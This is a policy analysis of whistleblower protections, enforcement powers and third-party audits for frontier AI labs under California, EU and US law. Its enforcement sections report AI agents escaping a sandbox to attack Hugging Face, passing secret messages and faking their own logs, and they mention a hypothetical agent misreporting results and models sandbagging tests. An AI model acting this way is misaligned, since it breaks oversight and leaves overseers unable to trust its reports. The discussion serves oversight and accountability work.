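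Sayidali and colleagues describe a dispute that shows why the burden of proof matters. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies. If her objections had qualified for protection and she had shown that they contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. But child-safety concerns would rarely meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so she would probably have needed to identify a violation of law.

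Section 98.6 of the California Labor Code, as FindLaw reproduces it, creates a rebuttable presumption of retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of certain protected acts. Those acts include conduct described in the chapter that contains section 1102.5, but SB 53's ban is in a newer chapter. The presumption therefore probably helps employees who report a violation but not those who report only a danger.

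Under Article 21 of the EU Whistleblower Directive, if someone shows that they made a protected report and suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on justified grounds. The Directive also requires temporary relief during the case and full compensation for the damage, both under national law.

Each member state also sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Germany's whistleblower act sets a basic maximum fine of €50,000 for retaliation, while French law allows up to three years in prison and a €45,000 fine. Either fine would be minor for a large AI company, though the prison term might deter a manager.

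### Remedies in California

The temporary injunction may be SB 53's most useful remedy. A covered employee who sues can ask a court to act before trial, perhaps by ordering the company to take them back. The employee has to show reasonable cause to believe the company broke the ban, and the judge must consider whether refusing the order would discourage other covered employees from asserting their rights. The order stays in force during an appeal, but it does not stop the company from disciplining the employee for unrelated conduct.

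The act is less clear about money. It allows a court to award attorney's fees to a successful plaintiff, but Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that it does not specify back pay, compensatory or punitive damages, or a proper deadline for suing. The omission is probably less serious than it looks, because the act preserves every other remedy under state law, and Luskin notes that California courts already recognize claims for dismissals that violate public policy. Even Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that advises employers, assumes in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* that damages are available.

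Section 1102.5 sets a small civil penalty for retaliation, up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, which goes to the worker. A large developer that publishes a false account of its pathogen trial faces a penalty of up to $1 million, reduced from $10 million in an earlier draft, according to a California Assembly analysis. If the company then dismisses the researcher who reported the falsehood, the penalty for the dismissal is at most $10,000. LawAI concludes that this amount will not deter such companies, though a lawsuit for damages might. Because the penalty is part of section 1102.5, it may not apply when an employee reports only a danger.

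California workers can also take many retaliation complaints to the state's Labor Commissioner, usually within a year. But the Commissioner's *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, a list dated June 2026, does not include SB 53's provision. An employee who reported a danger that broke no law may therefore have to go straight to court.

The company might also be able to keep the case out of court. Luskin points out that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, which require workers to bring disputes to a private arbitrator. California law bars employers from making such agreements a condition of employment, but according to the commissioner's list, an injunction blocks its enforcement where the Federal Arbitration Act applies. Arbitration has no jury, and evidence that a safety test was defective may never become public.

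### The federal route and its record

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would require workers to take retaliation complaints to the Department of Labor first. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. Under the text published by the U.S. Congress, a worker who won would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, compensatory damages and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or require arbitration first.

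The bill generally allows workers up to six years to sue, but they must first complain to the department, and the aviation procedures that govern those complaints set a 90-day deadline. A researcher who spent four months looking for a lawyer might lose the chance both to complain and to sue.

Gitau and colleagues criticize the bill for lacking an injunction like California's. The criticism is fair, but the borrowed procedures partly substitute for one. If investigators find reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, the department can order the worker reinstated even while the employer contests the finding.

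The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints for the Department of Labor and rarely upholds them. The best comparison for the federal bill is Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses the same burden of proof. According to its own figures, OSHA decided or closed 803 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints in fiscal years 2018 to 2023. It upheld 9, and another 156 ended in settlements, so about one worker in five obtained a favorable outcome. OSHA dismissed 466, workers withdrew 83, and 89 went to federal court.

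Results under all the laws OSHA enforces are similar. In 2023, OSHA upheld 23 of 3,649 complaints and another 868 ended in settlements, so 24 percent had outcomes counted as favorable to the whistleblower. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a rate of 21 percent in OSHA's data for 2007, again nearly all from settlements.

These figures show that a worker who goes to the department should expect a settlement or a dismissal, not a finding that the employer broke the law. They do not show how often workers who really suffered retaliation win, because some of the dismissed complaints were late or not covered by the law, and the data do not include what happened to the 89 cases in court.

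The department also has fewer staff to investigate complaints. Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that represents employers, reports in *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* that OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, when OSHA opened 3,352 cases. The department has proposed moving 38 of those employees to a new civil rights office, which would handle complaints outside workplace safety law, probably including those under the AI bill.

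### One claim from report to judgment

Elena Duarte is an invented researcher who works on biological risk for a large frontier developer in San Francisco. She is Portuguese and has an H-1B visa, which depends on her employer's sponsorship. Each year she earns $280,000 in salary and another $280,000 in shares. This split is realistic, since Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data showing median pay of about $557,000 for engineers at Anthropic, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Duarte's shares come from a $1.12 million grant that vests (becomes hers) in 16 quarterly parts, starting on 1 June 2025.

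On 2 March 2026, Duarte tells the attorney general and the head of research that the company republished the pathogen trial's old figure after a manager learned of the truncated answers. On 20 April, the company dismisses her for missing deadlines, and she loses 12 unvested parts worth $840,000. Her claim is strong because she had good reviews, the dismissal came 49 days after the report, and two colleagues who missed the same deadlines kept their jobs.

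Her best chance is an early injunction. If she sues on 1 May and a judge orders her reinstatement on 29 May, she will be back before the next shares vest on 1 June and before 19 June, when the 60-day grace period that immigration rules generally allow an H-1B worker runs out. If the federal bill had been in force, a worker who complained to the Labor Department on 1 May could not have sued until late October.

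Suppose instead that the judge refuses and Duarte returns to Portugal. After a year without work, she takes a university job that pays $120,000, and she wins her case on 20 April 2028. The table shows what she could recover for the two years, before interest and legal fees, with the shares at their original value.

| Item | Loss | California law | Federal bill, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, less university pay | $440,000 | $440,000 | $880,000 |
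| Shares that would have vested by judgment | $560,000 | $0 to $560,000 | $0 to $1,120,000 |
| Civil penalty paid to her | None | Up to $10,000 | None |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $440,000 to $1,010,000 | $880,000 to $2,000,000 |

The ranges are wide because it is unclear how a court would treat the shares. The federal bill doubles "back pay" but does not specify whether that includes equity. A court might include the shares and double them, treat them as ordinary damages and award them once, or reject the loss as too speculative. Gitau and colleagues report that courts have sometimes allowed damages for lost equity, but that in *Shah v. Skillz* a California court held that stock options are not wages. The court would also have to choose a date for valuing the missing shares, which would be worth $1.68 million if the company's value had tripled by 2028. Staff at a private company can often sell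 shares only when the company arranges it, so there may be no market price to use.

Another $280,000 in shares would have vested after the judgment. Reinstatement could restore them, but Duarte would need a new visa and would return to managers who had spent two years fighting her in court.

Sayidali and colleagues would explicitly define taking back equity as unlawful retaliation, and Gitau and colleagues would add equity to the bill's definition of back pay. Either change would help people like Duarte with little downside, because it would only make the award match how these companies pay their staff.

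Financial compensation cannot restore a worker's right to stay in the country after an employer ends visa sponsorship. California forbids employers to retaliate by contacting immigration authorities, but its list of banned practices does not include ending sponsorship. Gitau and colleagues propose treating retaliatory withdrawal of sponsorship as a violation and letting the worker stay and work in the country for up to two years at a time while the complaint is pending. This protection would begin on a credible showing of retaliation, well before any final ruling.

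A court also cannot repair an employee's reputation in a small industry. Section 1102.5 protects employees from retaliation for reports they made in an earlier job, but a company that never replies to an application is hard to sue. The section does give relatives some protection that SB 53 lacks. If Duarte's husband worked for the same company, it could not lawfully punish him for her report of a violation.

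### Contracts that keep employees silent

A company can silence people without dismissing them. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing vested equity. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting at risk equity that Sayidali and colleagues valued at nearly $2 million. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI said that it would not take back vested equity and released most former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his shares because of press coverage rather than legal protection.

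Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes a letter from whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. The whistleblowers said that other OpenAI agreements required staff to get approval before making federal disclosures and to give up any whistleblower reward. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

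SB 53 now forbids frontier developers from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from giving protected information to a permitted recipient. The federal bill would make such a term unenforceable. Neither would have solved Kokotajlo's problem, because he wanted to be free to warn the public. A company can still pay an employee not to criticize it in the press, provided the contract allows protected disclosures.

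Sayidali and colleagues object that the federal proposals help only people who have already spoken. They argue that an employee who does not know a clause is unenforceable will obey it, and they cite a March 2026 GAO report that found this effect. They recommend copying the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies to impede reports to the agency and applies even when nobody has stayed silent. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

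Their objection applies less to SB 53, which bans the contract itself and requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights. But the act sets no specific penalty for writing a banned clause, since its $1 million fines apply to other violations. An employee would usually have to challenge the clause in court, and someone who is too afraid of it to speak up is unlikely to sue.

### What a reporter may do with trade secrets

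Evidence of a faulty safety test often contains trade secrets, such as a model's design or the prompts that defeat its safeguards. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from liability under trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The immunity is narrow. It does not mention dangers that are legal, so it fits a report of a falsified trial better than a report of a lawful but dangerous model. It also does not excuse an employee who opens files without permission, and it does not cover disclosures to journalists.

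Employees outside the risk team could lose their protection under state law by attaching trade secrets to a report. Section 1102.5, in the text on FindLaw, does not apply when an employer acts against someone who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets. SB 53's own provision has no such exception, but the attorney general must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets before passing a covered employee's report to another part of government.

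A careful reporter therefore takes as little as possible. Duarte could describe the fault to the attorney general and attach the log that proves it. If she had also copied a folder of model designs to her laptop, the company would have had a separate reason to dismiss her. Employers do use such reasons, as OpenAI did when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

### Larger penalties and rewards

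Gitau and colleagues want Congress to fine companies up to 1 percent of their worldwide annual revenue for each act of retaliation, or up to $200 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. They also want to make deliberate retaliation a crime, with up to five years in prison if the worker had reported a serious danger. They argue that a manager can't treat a prison sentence as a business expense, the way a company can treat a $600,000 award.

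Penalties of this size would probably make companies more careful, but they matter only when somebody proves retaliation, which OSHA's record suggests seldom happens. A presumption of retaliation or a quick injunction would help more workers than a larger fine that the government rarely imposes.

Rewards could make up for losses that no court restores. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Luskin cites an analysis of a separate program for fraud against the government. It found that whistleblowers' tips accounted for nearly $53 billion, or about 70 percent, of the civil money the United States recovered from 1987 to 2023. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no reward. Luskin explains that Congress usually creates rewards only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not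 done for AI.

This model does not transfer easily to safety research. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $300,000, well below the $840,000 in shares that Duarte lost. Reporting an honest error or a lawful danger would earn no reward, because neither produces a fine. A reward could also tempt an employee to wait until a mistake became a violation. The SEC limits this problem by letting people who report internally first keep their place if they come to the agency within 120 days. Rewards make most sense for falsified results, where the company has a strong motive to hide the evidence. The SEC program may already apply if the company also misled its investors.

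### Employers' objections

Employers worry about leaks and about workers who use the law for their own ends. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets but concludes that the federal bill protects that interest. That seems right, because the bill does not shield workers who leak to competitors or the press.

The worry about opportunistic claims is more serious. An employee who expects to lose their job could file a report first and then blame the dismissal on it. Safety teams are especially exposed because their members report faults every week, so almost any dismissal will follow a report that might qualify for protection. A manager may keep a poor researcher rather than face a lawsuit in which the company must meet the "clear and convincing" standard. Seyfarth also records employers' criticism that awarding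 attorney's fees encourages workers to sue instead of settling.

The law already filters out many such claims. The worker needs evidence that the report contributed to the dismissal, and a company that recorded the performance problems beforehand has a good defense. This is why Conn Maciel Carey advises employers to document these decisions carefully. The Directive also requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information, a deterrent that the American laws lack. Congress could add a similar rule without discouraging honest researchers, because the penalties would not apply to mistaken reports.

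## What an authority can do with a report

A protected report gets a defective test corrected only if somebody acts on it. If the company won't, an official with power over the company has to take up the report, obtain the evidence and understand it well enough to act. California can punish a false safety claim but has struggled to get the records behind such claims. The EU's AI Office has broader powers. In the US, no federal agency has clear responsibility for catastrophic AI risks.

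### California's two offices

Suppose an engineer calls the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline about the truncated answers in the pathogen trial. According to LawAI, the office must refer hotline calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. If the engineer says the company misstated the result, that authority is the attorney general's own office, the only one that can sue for SB 53's civil penalties.

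If a report concerns a danger that breaks no law, no authority is clearly responsible for acting on it. LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behavior. A covered employee can therefore be fully protected for giving a warning that no official has to act on.

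SB 53 also sets no deadline for the attorney general to answer a report. A company must send monthly updates to an employee who uses its anonymous channel, but an employee who writes to the state may hear nothing. LawAI adds that the state's channels do not guarantee anonymity or confidentiality. That slightly overstates the problem, because the Labor Code requires officials to keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during their initial review.

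Developers file their confidential risk summaries with the Office of Emergency Services, so an employee's report that a test was invalid may go to a different office from the company's summary of that test. LawAI urges the two offices to work closely together.

Starting in 2027, the attorney general will issue anonymized yearly summaries of employees' reports, and the Office of Emergency Services will issue summaries of critical safety incidents, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the law firm ZwillGen. Readers may learn roughly how many employees came forward, but probably not which company's research they criticized or whether anyone corrected it. No figures on employees' reports appear to be public yet.

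### The Hugging Face breach

California's system had its first serious test after OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

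One of the statute's four types of critical safety incident requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI was testing their hacking skill, and it is not obvious that such a test is designed to elicit faked logs. The state's better argument is that the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is hard to prove from an attempt to steal test answers.

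An OpenAI employee might therefore have had reasonable cause to report that the company had failed to notify the state. The law would have protected that employee even though the office that receives incident reports thought OpenAI did not have to file one. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, have since called for a stronger SB 53.

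California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and announced it the next day. According to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), the investigation covers incidents resulting from the company's operations and models, and the office is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

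The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered the subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company did admit to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. An insider could tell investigators that a particular log exists, so that they can demand it by name and notice if the company leaves it out.

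Bonta sued on 16 November, four months after the breach, under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, rather than seeking SB 53's penalties. Much of the complaint concerns a safety claim. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, who replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified.

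The suit may partly answer LawAI's objection about dangers that break no law. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that the community shares, so the state does not have to show a violation of SB 53. If the court accepts the theory, the attorney general will have a basis for acting on some dangers for which SB 53 makes nobody responsible. But Bonta can cite an attack on another company's servers, and a test log suggesting that a model might one day help someone make a pathogen would be much weaker evidence of a nuisance.

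The money at stake is uncertain. Xinhua reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law, along with restitution and the surrender of profits. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. They could be far larger if the court counted every misled customer. Bonta also requests court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, and these probably matter more to the company than the money.

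Nothing public suggests that the investigation, the subpoena or the suit began with a whistleblower. Hugging Face announced the breach itself, and OpenAI then identified its own models as the attackers. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the general risk of losing control of AI, but these quotes are opinions, not inside evidence about the tests. A confidential tip is still possible, because covered employees' reports are exempt from the public records law. The attorney general does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 itself against any company.

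Bonta also has leverage over OpenAI because the company needed his office's consent when it restructured in 2025. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a concession that safety "will be prioritized". His office would have fewer ways to press another developer if an insider there made a report. Other states can use ordinary consumer law. For example, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI over the July breach under a section of the state code that long predates frontier AI.

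### An accusation built from public documents

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, and it did not need an insider to do so. It said that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute, which centered on the meaning of a few words. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first to reach that level. Its framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before the release.

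OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safety report published with the model had clarified it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model.

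Anyone can read the framework and judge its wording, but whether the model lacked long-range autonomy is a question about internal safety research, on which outsiders had much less evidence. OpenAI conceded that it has no definitive way to measure this ability. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project could answer only that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for autonomous work. An employee who had seen the substitute tests could say whether their results were close, and whether anyone had interpreted the framework OpenAI's way before the release.

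The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has announced no action on the accusation since. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, predicted this sort of difficulty in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It argued that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

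### What the AI Office can demand

European law entitles the reporter to an answer, at least from national authorities. Under Article 11 of the Whistleblower Directive, these authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently, give feedback within three to six months and tell the reporter the final outcome. They may close a case that is clearly minor.

The article binds the authorities that member states designate but does not set the same deadlines for EU bodies such as the AI Office. A researcher who writes directly to the AI Office therefore reaches officials who know the subject but has a weaker claim to a prompt reply. It is also less clear how long the researcher must wait before going public.

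Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had powers over general-purpose models that go well beyond a subpoena. Article 91 of the AI Act allows the European Commission, acting through the office, to demand documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through a programming interface or deeper technical means, including the source code. The Commission can then ask the provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

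Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the limit would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. A company can also be fined for sending misleading information or refusing access to its model. A response like the one California says it received from OpenAI could therefore itself be an offense.

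Article 92 also lets the AI Office conduct an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, even if nobody suspects a breach. The result is the reverse of California's gap, because the AI Office could investigate a danger that broke no law, but the Directive would protect the employee who reported it only if they reasonably believed it involved a breach.

The AI Office does not appear to have published figures on the reports it has received, and no fine under these powers is public. Four months is short for such a case because the Commission must give a provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before fining it.

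### The gap in Washington

SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", but LawAI notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not create such an authority. Under the bill, the Department of Labor would decide whether a company had punished a researcher, but not whether the researcher was right about the test.

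The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing center in the Department of Commerce, is the federal body best suited to judging the test. OpenAI (2025) argued in a letter about California's plans that CAISI can carry out reviews "that a state simply cannot do", including tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. OpenAI had an interest in avoiding separate state rules, but its argument has some merit for biological and nuclear risks, where the data needed to judge an answer may be classified. However, CAISI depends on companies' cooperation, and a whistleblower's report does not entitle it to demand a model or a log.

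The Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to produce documents and can sue over deceptive claims, which could include a false statement that a product had passed a safety test. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports emerged at the end of September 2026 that the commission was likely to escalate a probe into OpenAI and other developers. The commission has not said what prompted the probe, and no public evidence connects it to a whistleblower. The commission's power to sue over deception may not cover a defective test of a model that never leaves the company, because the test may not deceive any customer.

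### What it takes to check a disputed study

How much an official needs depends on the alleged flaw. The table uses the flaws from the earlier examples.

| Allegation | Evidence that could settle it | Must someone run the model? |
|---|---|---|
| A report gives a lower figure than the logs | The report and the original logs | No |
| A report leaves out one of three trials | A complete record of trials, including abandoned ones | No |
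| The company never ran a promised trial | The framework, staff schedules and computing records | No |
| An AI agent misclassified most of the conversations it read | The conversations and the agent's instructions | Usually not |
| Software cut off the model's answers | The raw answers, the test software and the same version of the model | Usually, to learn how much the fault mattered |

An ordinary investigator could handle the first three with a subpoena and some time. Checking the misclassified conversations also takes basic statistics. The agent reported that 0.1 percent of 50,000 conversations were deceptive, and the employee says the true rate is about 4 percent. An official could draw 300 conversations at random and have two people read them. About 12 should be deceptive if the employee is right, and most likely none if the agent is right. The official needs access to the full set,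 because a company that chose the 300 could choose harmless ones.

The effect of the truncated answers is harder to establish. Logs might show that the software cut off 30 percent of the answers, but not how the volunteers would have done with complete ones. To find out, officials would have to repeat the trial with new volunteers or, more cheaply, ask biologists to compare the complete answers with the shortened ones. Both methods require the version of the model that the company tested, with the same safeguard settings, and secure premises, since a complete answer might contain real instructions for making a pathogen. Honest errors like this one take an authority the most work to investigate, and the people who report them have the least legal protection.

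Officials cannot assume that logs are accurate. OpenAI's agents faked some of their logs, so an investigator needs records that the agents could not have changed, such as network traffic that a separate system recorded.

California has started to build this capacity. In February 2026 Bonta said his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight program, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, is a thorough guide to the work that remains. It describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then verify what the companies say.

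A year after the act passed, California had not finished building its capacity to verify reports. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the state must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They treat some basic questions as unsettled, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incoming reports. One co-author, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the state has recruited at least one person who knows the field.

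A government can also bring in outside experts, as the AI Office may do when it evaluates a model. SB 53 gives the attorney general no comparable power to evaluate models, so any experts California hired would have to work mainly from what the company handed over or a court ordered it to produce.

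## What independent third-party review examines

In a third-party review, outside experts can examine a safety claim before anyone has complained about it. But people use the word "audit" for several quite different activities, and an auditor could do one of them flawlessly without noticing that software had cut off the model's answers in the pathogen trial.

### Three activities that people call an audit

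A compliance audit compares what a company did with what it promised in its frontier AI framework. The auditor of the pathogen trial would confirm that the trial took place, that biologists graded the answers as promised and that the published score matches the logs. The trial with the truncated answers would pass the audit unless the company had promised to check the test software.

Outside testing produces new evidence, because the reviewer repeats the company's test or designs a different one. A reviewer who ran the pathogen trial with other software would get complete answers and probably a higher score, and the mismatch would give somebody a reason to look for the cause. Using the company's software again would repeat the mistake. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside laboratories applied their own methods to early versions of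 GPT-5. Some of them could read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

In an evidence review, the reviewer judges whether the company's own tests support its conclusion. A reviewer who read the raw answers from the pathogen trial would see that many stopped mid-sentence. OpenAI chose evidence review for gpt-oss, a model with public weights. The company had trained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat that experiment, so reviewers spent several weeks examining its methods and results. OpenAI changed the experiment in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations.

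| Flaw in the pathogen trial | Compliance audit | Outside testing | Evidence review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software cut off the answers | Only if the framework required a check of the software | Yes, if the reviewer uses different software | Yes, if the reviewer reads the raw answers |
| The report leaves out one of three runs | Yes, with a complete record of runs | Only a hint, if the new results are worse | Yes, with a complete record of runs |
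| The report gives a lower figure than the logs | Yes | Only a hint, if the new results are worse | Yes, if the reviewer sees the logs |
| The company never ran the trial | Yes | No, though a new test would supply the missing evidence | Yes, if the reviewer asks for the data |

A review METR published in May 2026 shows how a conclusion can be right while the evidence for it is poor. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey about how staff used the model. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before automating it completely.

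METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. A thorough compliance audit might have caught the miscounted answer, but not the weak inference from the survey. METR also published an updated review to cover the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

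Reviewers can also judge how well a public statement represents the private evidence behind it. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 stated that AI had less than doubled research speed. In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, but only readers of the private version could see how close that estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk was low, but also finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning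 threshold.

### Levels of access and assurance

How much a reviewer can find depends on what the company lets them see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for this access, defining an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. This definition covers all three activities.

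They also want auditors to examine the whole company. A model can pass every test and still be dangerous if the company stores its weights carelessly or ignores warnings from its monitors. A model can also do harm without ever leaving the company. Auditors would therefore need to interview staff and have access to the model's internals, training processes, and records of computing use and management decisions. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive documents on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

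Brundage and colleagues rank audits by four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

- **AAL-1** was the best existing practice in January 2026. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, so they depend less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the company.
- At **AAL-3**, auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted.
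- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company.

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the two highest levels, for technical and organizational reasons. Finding an honest error doesn't require that much access, since a company with nothing to hide will hand over the raw answers if a reviewer thinks to ask for them. A deliberately hidden run is much harder to find. A reviewer at AAL-1 might never learn that it happened, and even at AAL-2 a determined company might conceal it.

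An audit can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its software can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. If auditors approved the safeguards on one version of a model, for example, the company could not cite that approval for a later version with different safeguards.

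Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, nonprofit and private evaluators that already review AI companies. They know the practical obstacles well, but their organizations would gain work and influence if governments adopted the plan.

### Illinois's audit law

Illinois is the first US state to require such audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that every large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the act and assess its internal controls. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The act uses the same revenue and computing thresholds as California's SB 53, from which the state's legislature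 removed a proposed audit requirement.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an engrossed bill that predates the version Pritzker signed, places the audit requirement in the same section as the duty to follow a published framework, the duty to summarize risk assessments and the ban on materially false or misleading statements. An auditor therefore has to check compliance with the ban as well as confirm that the right documents exist. For the pathogen trial, the auditor would have to compare what the company wrote with what its researchers found, which should expose an omitted run or a false figure.

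The bill does not require the auditor to repeat a test or judge whether it was scientifically sound. It also has the same good-faith exemption as SB 53, so a company that did not know about the truncated answers could receive a clean report. A good auditor might ask who checks the test software when assessing internal controls, but the controls being assessed are those that keep the company in compliance.

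The company chooses and pays the auditor. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but the audit provisions do not stop a company from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one the following year. Brundage and colleagues would limit this by standardizing the terms of engagement. They would also make people wait before moving between an AI company and an audit firm.

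The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act, but the company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises without taking notes or making copies. In the audit report, the auditor must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviation and describe the audit method. The lead auditor must sign the report.

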